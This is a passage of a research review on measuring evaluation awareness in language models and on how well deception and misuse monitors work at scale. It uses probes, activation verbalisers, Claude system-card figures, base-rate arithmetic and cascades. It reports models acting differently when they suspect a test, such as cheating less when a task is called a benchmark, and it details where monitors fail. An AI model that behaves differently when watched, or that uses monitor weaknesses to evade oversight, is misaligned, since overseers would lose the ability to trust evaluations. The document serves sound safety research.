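Paired training raised the d′ within benchmark format to 3.6. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as recovering "a genuine context signal". But the paired probe may have learned what ShareGPT users ask about, because all the real requests, including the rewritten ones, came from ShareGPT and none of the tests did. The held-out prompts came from the same sources, so they can't rule this out. The free-form tests are also a weak stand-in, because the first line of a dialogue gives a model little reason to suspect a test.

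Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from two collections of harmful requests used in safety testing. Neither probe classified any of them as a test. The model may have represented them as real requests, or the paired probe may detect only the kinds of test in its training data. Testing the paired probe on new sources, in both formats, would help decide between these explanations.

### Answers, activations and behaviour

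Nayan and colleagues gave Devbunova's prompts to 32 open models and asked the models which ones were tests. The best AUROC was 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.491, about chance, although the paired probe had separated the same kinds of prompt almost perfectly in that model's activations. Either the model has information about context that it doesn't use in its answers, or the probe relies on traces of the prompts' source that the model doesn't connect with testing.

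Rewording produced a similar gap. Paraphrasing questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's own answers from 58% to 34%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The probe therefore does not depend on exact wording, but it could still be using the topic, which stays the same in a paraphrase.

A change in behaviour is also hard to interpret. Nayan and colleagues sent the same harmful requests to 35 models with different introductions. Saying that a grader would assess the response lowered the average compliance rate by 4.8 percentage points, and saying that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. An observer could not tell from the drop alone which of these opposite messages the models had received.

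The study then correlated six awareness-related measures with one another across the models. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests in chat transcripts changed their behaviour less when the framing of harmful requests changed. Skill at recognising tests had a correlation of −0.11 with the strength of the probe's signal. With 32 to 36 models per comparison, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3, but it would probably have detected a single strong trait behind all six measures. A d′ for one measure is therefore a poor guide to the others.

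What a model writes about being tested is also a poor guide to its activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the probes had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness. The correlation between a prompt's probe score and the awareness shown in the output never exceeded 0.19. A strong correlation would have been difficult to obtain, because every prompt in this comparison came from a test and very few outputs mentioned testing. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made four of the models mention testing more often.

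In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams came closer to having labels for awareness by training coding models to use more type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds) when a task looked like a test. A difference in type hints between tests and real tasks then shows that the model distinguishes them in some way.

Researchers resampled the reasoning of a Nemotron model until it contained no detectable mention of being tested. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like tasks. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the difference was 65 points. Probes trained only on prompts unrelated to coding had an AUROC of 0.81 (d′ = 1.2) on the Nemotron model's responses and 0.71 (d′ = 0.8) on the Qwen model's. So the probes generalised to coding tasks, but the signal was weaker in the Qwen model, whose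 behaviour differed more. Training had created the difference in behaviour, so awareness that arises without such training could be easier or harder to read.

### Putting activations into words

A probe needs a direction chosen in advance. Natural language autoencoders translate an activation into a short text instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model for this. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a description, and a reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

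‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. Both copies first learn from ordinary summaries, which keeps the descriptions readable. The finished autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they often contain false details. For example, a description generated from a passage about Korean history may name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims are more reliable when they are about general themes rather than specific details, or when they recur over several tokens.

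To measure evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and had another model check the descriptions for signs that Claude believed it was being tested. They flagged a transcript if at least one description showed such signs. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested.

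The measure also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have reflected the topic rather than a belief that the model was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4% as an approximate noise floor. But with only 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% in a test is weak evidence of awareness.

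The rate of flagged transcripts also depends on how many descriptions are sampled, because one description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If errors are independent across tokens, a 4% false-alarm rate per transcript means about 0.08% per token. Sampling 300 tokens would raise the rate per transcript to 22% without any change in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model believes it is in a test.

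In such comparisons, the measure behaved as expected. Rewriting test prompts to sound more realistic reduced measured awareness or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations tested. In one example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. That rewrite changed both the format and the realism, so it can't separate their effects. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the activations raised the measure in all six evaluations tested, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

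### Measurements inside Claude models

Anthropic has used these readings, alongside probes, to check new models before release. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes automated audits in which another model puts Claude into difficult situations. Anthropic first removed transcripts that openly mentioned evaluation, then took readings at the start of each of Claude's turns.

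Of the remaining turns, 7.6% showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and 9.4% were ambiguous. For comparison, Anthropic found unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, or 0.3%. A probe built from contrasting prompts was noisy and agreed only weakly with the readings.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compares three measures of test awareness. The first is the average of the scores for three probe directions. Each direction's score is its highest value among 300 tokens, expressed in standard deviations from the average for real coding sessions. The second measure is the share of the same tokens whose descriptions indicate awareness. This share does not automatically rise with the number of tokens, unlike the chance of flagging a transcript when a single description is enough. For the third, Anthropic asks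 the model afterwards how likely it is that the transcript came from a test.

All three measures distinguished audits from real coding sessions, and all three rose with how suspicious another model rated the scenario. But they correlated only weakly with one another. They differed most on audits built from real coding sessions, which most closely match real use. On these audits, the probe scores were about the same as in actual sessions, while the descriptions and follow-up answers indicated much more awareness. The probes may have missed this awareness, but the other measures may also overstate it, particularly the follow-up question, which gives the model a chance to work out something it had not considered before.

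Suppressing a direction can show whether it affects behaviour. In Mythos 5, suppressing one of three directions, the one for behaving differently when observed, made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. The other two had smaller and less consistent effects. One of those two came from a single pair of prompts and may also make the model friendlier. Some control directions unrelated to testing changed misbehaviour by similar amounts, which weakens the case that awareness of being tested was responsible.

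Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the newest figures, from the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, which reports awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigating model examines each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A transcript counts as showing awareness if it scores at least 6, which requires a link between awareness and something the model did.

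This 43% is not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted single turns and did not require an effect on behaviour. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour. A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. It tested Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with additional safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that, in one task designed to tempt models into cheating, adding a line that called the task part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose the prompt change that had looked most telling in earlier tests.

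### From flagged cases to a rate

Deciding whether a model is aware in one transcript requires a high d′. Estimating how often it is aware does not, provided that the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate are known. The flagged share is made up of hits and false alarms:

flagged share = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

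If a detector with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 20% of transcripts, the true rate of test awareness is 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. Out of 1,000 transcripts, the detector would flag about 162 of the 231 in which the model was aware and 38 of the others. Nearly one in five flags would be wrong and 69 cases would be missed, yet the estimated rate would have a standard error of only about 2 percentage points. With a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the standard error would be nearly 6 points, though using more transcripts could reduce it.

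Adding more transcripts does not correct a wrong estimate of the false-alarm rate. Researchers can estimate this rate from real use, where they expect little test awareness, but it may be higher in tests. Fictional companies, dramatic dilemmas and benchmark layouts could set off a detector even when the model has not recognized the test. The next table holds the flagged share at 20% and the hit rate at 70%.

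| False-alarm rate in tests | True rate of awareness in tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 15% | 9% |
| 20% | 0% |

Someone who measured a false-alarm rate of 5% on real use and applied it to tests would report 23% in every row. Comparing the raw shares of flagged transcripts is also unreliable. Suppose a model is aware in 10% of transcripts in both settings, and the detector's hit rate is 70% in both, but its false-alarm rate is 15% in tests and 1% in real use. The detector would flag 20.5% of tests and 7.9% of real transcripts, even though the model is aware equally often in both.

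For Mythos Preview, the estimated true rate depends heavily on these unknowns. If the false-alarm rate in the audits was 0.3%, as in real coding sessions, and the hit rate was 70%, then the 7.6% of turns flagged would imply a true rate of 10%. If the hit rate was only 30%, the true rate would be 25%. With a 70% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, it would be 4%. Anthropic warns that false readings may be more common in high-stakes real use than in coding sessions, and says in the June system card that it lacks a reliable source of comparable high-stakes transcripts.

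Some flags in real use may be correct, since a model may wrongly suspect a test there. If the detector flags a model more often when it suspects a test than when it doesn't, the share of real-use cases flagged is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate in real use, apart from sampling error. This limit does not apply to the audits.

The hit rate is harder to measure because it requires cases in which the model is known to be aware. Transcripts in which the model mentions a test could substitute, but awareness that the model states may be unusually strong in its activations. Detection can fail even in these transcripts. In an evaluation that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, descriptions of its activations indicated awareness less often than its own words did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to reading only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long,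 and they found that even tokens next to an explicit mention of a test often showed no sign of awareness.

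## Monitoring at scale

An AI company that checks every conversation for lies has to do something about each alarm, such as blocking the reply or asking a person to review it. Almost all of these alarms can be false even if the detector rarely makes a mistake, because honest conversations vastly outnumber deceptive ones.

### From error rates to precision

Let π be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Out of N conversations, πN contain lies and the detector flags HπN of them. It also flags F(1 − π)N honest conversations. The precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore

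precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F).

Dividing the correct alarms by the false ones gives a form that is easier to reason with:

correct alarms / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × H/F.

The base rate sets the starting odds, and the detector multiplies them by H/F.

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day and its model lies in 100 of them. A detector with a d′ of 3, about the level of the best sabotage probes in *Telling FIBS*, has a hit rate of 46% at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. It would catch 46 lies and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 200 alarms would be correct. If each alarm took five minutes to review, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers, and they would never see the other 54 lies. The company also couldn't tell from the daily number of alarms whether the model had lied at all, because 46 extra alarms are well within the random variation of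 a count near 10,000.

The same detector at the same threshold looks very different at other base rates.

| Share of conversations with a lie | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 4.4% |
| 0.001% (the example) | 0.5% |

Many test datasets are close to the top row, so a detector that looks almost perfect in a paper can be nearly useless on real traffic.

Raising the threshold improves precision but catches fewer lies. With a d′ of 3, a threshold high enough for half of the alarms to be correct would catch only 2 of the 100 lies. Catching 80 lies with only 80 false alarms requires a false-alarm rate of 0.0008%, which puts the threshold 4.31 standard deviations above the honest mean. The threshold must also be 0.84 standard deviations below the mean for lies, so d′ has to be about 5.2. The next table gives the d′ needed to catch 80 lies a day with various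 numbers of false alarms.

| False alarms a day | Precision | d′ needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 3.9 | 0.9973 |
| 1,000 | 7% | 4.6 | 0.9994 |
| 80 | 50% | 5.2 | 0.9999 |
| 8 | 91% | 5.6 | 0.99997 |

It may be easier to raise the base rate of lies among monitored conversations than to raise d′. For example, if half of the lies occurred in 100,000 conversations where the model could run code, monitoring only those would catch 23 lies with 100 false alarms. Precision would rise from 0.5% to 19% with the same detector and threshold, but the company would miss the other half of the lies.

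### Screening 10,000 employees for ten spies

Several US agencies face this problem when they screen employees with the polygraph, which measures heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical test of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The example assumes an AUROC of 0.90, which is higher than the Council expected polygraphs to achieve in practice.

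| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| High | 2 | 39 | 5% |

An agency using the low threshold has to investigate about 1,600 people to find eight spies, while the high threshold reduces the number investigated to 41 but misses eight spies. The National Research Council used the equal-variance model for such calculations and warned against taking the exact numbers literally, although it expected the orders of magnitude to hold.

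At the low threshold, the spy detector produces about 200 false alarms for each spy caught. The lie detector in the earlier example produces about 215 for each lie caught, although its d′ is 3 and the spy detector's AUROC of 0.90 implies a d′ of 1.8. The lie detector does no better because lies in that example are 100 times rarer than spies in this one.

Polygraphs look much better in criminal investigations, where many of the people tested are guilty. If half of the suspects are guilty and a test with an AUROC of 0.80 catches half of the guilty ones, 81% of the people who fail are guilty. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 0.4% of the people who fail the same test would be guilty. The National Research Council concluded that the base rate matters far more than the test's accuracy or its threshold. That is true for tests as weak as the polygraph, but a detector with a d′ of 5.2 can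 have an H/F of 100,000, which is enough to offset even the base rate in the conversation example.

Passing a test with a high threshold is also weak evidence of innocence. In the polygraph example, it lowers the probability that an employee is a spy from 0.10% to 0.08%. The National Research Council worried that officials treated people who passed as "cleared". It argued that Robert Hanssen, who spied while working for the FBI, might easily have passed a series of such tests. An operator who relaxed other safeguards because a probe flagged nothing would make the same mistake.

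The National Research Council concluded in a report that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, although it might still deter spies or prompt confessions. Congress directed the Department of Energy to take the report into account in revising its polygraph programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

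### A high AUROC and no detections

A false-alarm budget is the highest false-alarm rate an operator will accept. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested whether monitors could stay within such budgets on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B. After the agent read the hidden instructions, but before it acted, the monitors predicted whether it would carry them out.

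The agent attempted each case ten times with different random seeds. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts set off the monitor, and as a hit if any of its unsafe attempts did. Seventy-five cases had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

| What the monitor used | False alarms, 5% budget | Hits, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Hits, 10% budget |
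|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over tokens | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |
| Last token's activation | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Visible text and tool information | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Last token's activation and visible information | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |

The monitor that averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. The equal-variance formulas predict that it would catch 64% of unsafe attempts at a 5% false-alarm rate, but it caught none of the 38 cases. This is partly because the AUROC was measured on single attempts, while the false-alarm budget covered ten attempts together, which requires a higher threshold.

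At the 10% budget, the monitors that used the last token's activation raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. If the test cases had been like the ones used to set the threshold, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would have been 0.2%. The two sets contained different user tasks, so the scores of safe attempts probably shifted between them. Adding activations to the visible information also didn't help at this budget, since the monitors with and without them caught the same unsafe cases.

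This was a small test of one small agent, and the unsafe behavior was obeying an attacker, which is not the same as lying. The study's plan required at least 40 unsafe cases, but there were only 38. Averaging the activations was a secondary analysis, and catching 0 of 38 cases is compatible with a true hit rate of up to about 9%. The results show that a monitor can have a good AUROC and still be useless as an alarm, but they don't show that this is common.

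### Many chances to raise a false alarm

If a monitor reads the same case n times, each reading has a false-alarm rate of p, and the errors are independent, then the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a task is 23% with five readings, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. If the readings always agree, it stays at 5%. We therefore can't estimate the false-alarm rate per task well from the rate per reading unless we also know how strongly the errors are correlated.

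Long conversations make false alarms harder to control. Suppose a probe scores 1,000 tokens in a conversation and raises an alarm if any one of them crosses the threshold. If errors are independent across tokens, keeping false alarms to 0.1% per conversation requires a false-alarm rate of 0.0001% per token. To catch 46% of lies that affect only one token, the probe would then need a d′ of 4.7 on that token, compared with 3 if it scored only that token.

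The remedy is to set the threshold on whole conversations. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* for a probe that scores every token an agent reads or writes, because one false alarm can interrupt an entire session. They chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in their validation data. On new sessions from the same sources, the probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless ones and caught 93.1% of the harmful passages.

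### How many honest cases a threshold needs

An operator could set a threshold at the highest score among m honest cases. The threshold is too low if all m cases happen to score below the point that a share α of honest cases exceed, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. Keeping this risk below δ requires

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the smallest m is as follows.

| False-alarm budget, α | Independent honest cases needed |
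|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0008% | about 374,000 |

These are the minimum numbers of honest cases needed to certify a threshold, and they don't guarantee that it will catch anything. A threshold set with 59 cases has an average false-alarm rate of 1.7%, below the 5% limit. For a detector with a d′ of 3, moving from 5% to 1.7% lowers the hit rate from 91% to 81%. More honest cases allow a lower threshold. The AgentDojo test had 100, and its certified 5% threshold was the second-highest score among them.

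*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* also tried to certify a monitor for a web-browsing agent. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but 23 independent negatives were too few to certify it even at a 10% false-alarm budget, so the monitor never raised an alarm. The paper does not count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

A company with millions of conversations a day can collect enough cases to measure a monitor's false-alarm rate more easily than a researcher can. If only 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a lie, the share of ordinary traffic that the monitor flags is almost exactly its false-alarm rate, so nobody has to label the conversations. This estimate stops working when the false-alarm rate is near 0.0008%, because correct alarms could then make up half of the total.

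A certified threshold is also valid only for the kind of traffic used to set it. At a stricter setting meant to produce 1% false alarms, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.09% of harmless coding sessions but 2.00% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. The operator's actual false-alarm rate would depend on how many security professionals used the product.

### Why a bell curve cannot replace the missing data

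Fitting a normal distribution to 1,000 honest scores is not a reliable way to find the 0.0008% point without the 374,000 cases. The highest of 1,000 normal scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the threshold in the example is at 4.31. The data contain almost no information about the curve that far out, so the calculated threshold depends on the assumption that the curve is still normal there.

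The detector with a d′ of 5.2 catches 80 lies with 80 false alarms. If 0.1% of honest conversations, perhaps requests for crime fiction, scored just like lies, that would be 10,000 conversations a day, and 80% of them would cross the threshold. These would add about 8,000 false alarms and reduce the detector's precision from 50% to 1%. A sample of 1,000 honest conversations would have a 37% chance of containing none of these conversations.

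Small errors in the fit matter too, even if the scores are normal. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the estimate, a threshold meant for 5% false alarms produces 6.7%. The threshold meant for 0.0008% produces about 440 false alarms a day instead of 80, more than five times as many.

The required d′ of 5.2 is therefore a rough guide to how good a detector must be, but it should not be used to choose the detector's threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* avoids extrapolation by setting thresholds only at observed scores. Even a test with no false alarms does not show that the false alarm rate is low enough. Some of the text classifiers that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate still extends to 0.12%, which would mean 12,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations.

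Better reporting would make these problems easier to see. *PSA*, a forum post about detectors of misalignment, recommends reporting hit rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On linear axes, false-alarm rates below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the plot's width.

### Probes for very long prompts

Google DeepMind developed the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the results informed the probes it now uses on Gemini. It trained most of the paper's probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request appeared before, after or among whole code repositories. How a probe combined its token scores greatly affected its performance.

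| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

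A plain average drowns a short request in hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest token score keeps the request visible, but it also gives every harmless token a chance to raise a false alarm. Averaging over ten tokens and then taking the highest average reduces the noise in each score without diluting the request much. (The probes also differ in other ways, such as whether they use a small neural network, so the table does not isolate the effect of pooling.)

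An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts, but training it required 22 times the resources.

Google chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. Even with this weighting, one missed lie would count as much as 10,000 false alarms in the example of 10 million conversations. This is because one percentage point of false alarms is 100,000 conversations, while one percentage point of misses is a single lie. The probe that Google selected for further experiments, in the last row of the table, flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, which would be 70,000 conversations a day.

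### Cascades

An operator can handle that many flags if each one only triggers a closer look. In a cascade, a probe that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate monitor. Google's version uses two thresholds, accepting the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sending the cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

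*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic that screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores Claude's activations during every exchange. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier scores the text, and the system bases its decision on a weighted sum of both scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At 10 million exchanges a day, that would be 550,000 sent to the second classifier and 5,000 flagged. The system adds about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

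The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. The trial could not measure the hit rate because nobody knew how many attacks the traffic contained. Cunningham and colleagues instead had people try to break the system, and about 198,000 attempts produced one serious vulnerability.

A cascade saves money even if its two detectors make the same errors, but it reduces false alarms only if their errors differ. Suppose a probe passes on 5% of honest conversations, and a text reader has a 0.1% false-alarm rate. On 10 million honest conversations, the reader alone would raise 10,000 false alarms. In a cascade with independent errors, it would check only 500,000 of those conversations and raise 500. But if the probe also flags every honest conversation that the reader would flag, the cascade still raises 10,000. Crime fiction could easily cause such shared errors,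 since it may look like deception in both the text and the activations.

The next table uses the formula for combining two correlated readings to cover the cases between these extremes. It assumes that a probe with a d′ of 3 and a reader with a d′ of 4.2 both score every conversation, that their scores are combined optimally, and that the threshold catches 80 of the 100 lies.

| Correlation between the detectors' noise | Combined d′ | False alarms a day | Precision |
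|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 80 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 4.7 | 680 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 2,500 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 3,900 | 2% |

Two detectors that are each too weak alone reach the required d′ of 5.2 together if their noise is independent. If their noise has a correlation of 0.7, the probe adds almost nothing to the reader. A real cascade would do slightly worse than the table shows, because lies that the probe misses never reach the reader.

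There is some evidence that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, even though that pair took more compute to run. They measured these correlations on attempted attacks, but the number of false alarms depends on how the errors correlate on harmless traffic, where they could correlate differently.

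Medicine uses cascades too, as when doctors follow up a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy. The National Research Council noted that the polygraph has no equivalent of the biopsy, only slow and expensive investigations. Lie detection in language models may also lack such a follow-up test. A reader can often recognise a request for a weapon, but a lie may look exactly like an honest mistake, so reading the text may add little to the probe's score.

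### When the model changes

Further training can change the signal, so a measured signal-to-noise ratio can go out of date. Even an update that barely changes the ratio can make a threshold unreliable. Shire and Kim (2026) found this with probes that detect harmful prompts, in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each threshold for 1% false alarms, then replaced the language model with a newer release without changing the probe or the threshold. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1% to 15% while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Another update cut the hit rate from 74% to 37% with hardly any change in AUROC. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold brought false alarms back to about 1% in all nine tests of the study's first phase, without new labels.
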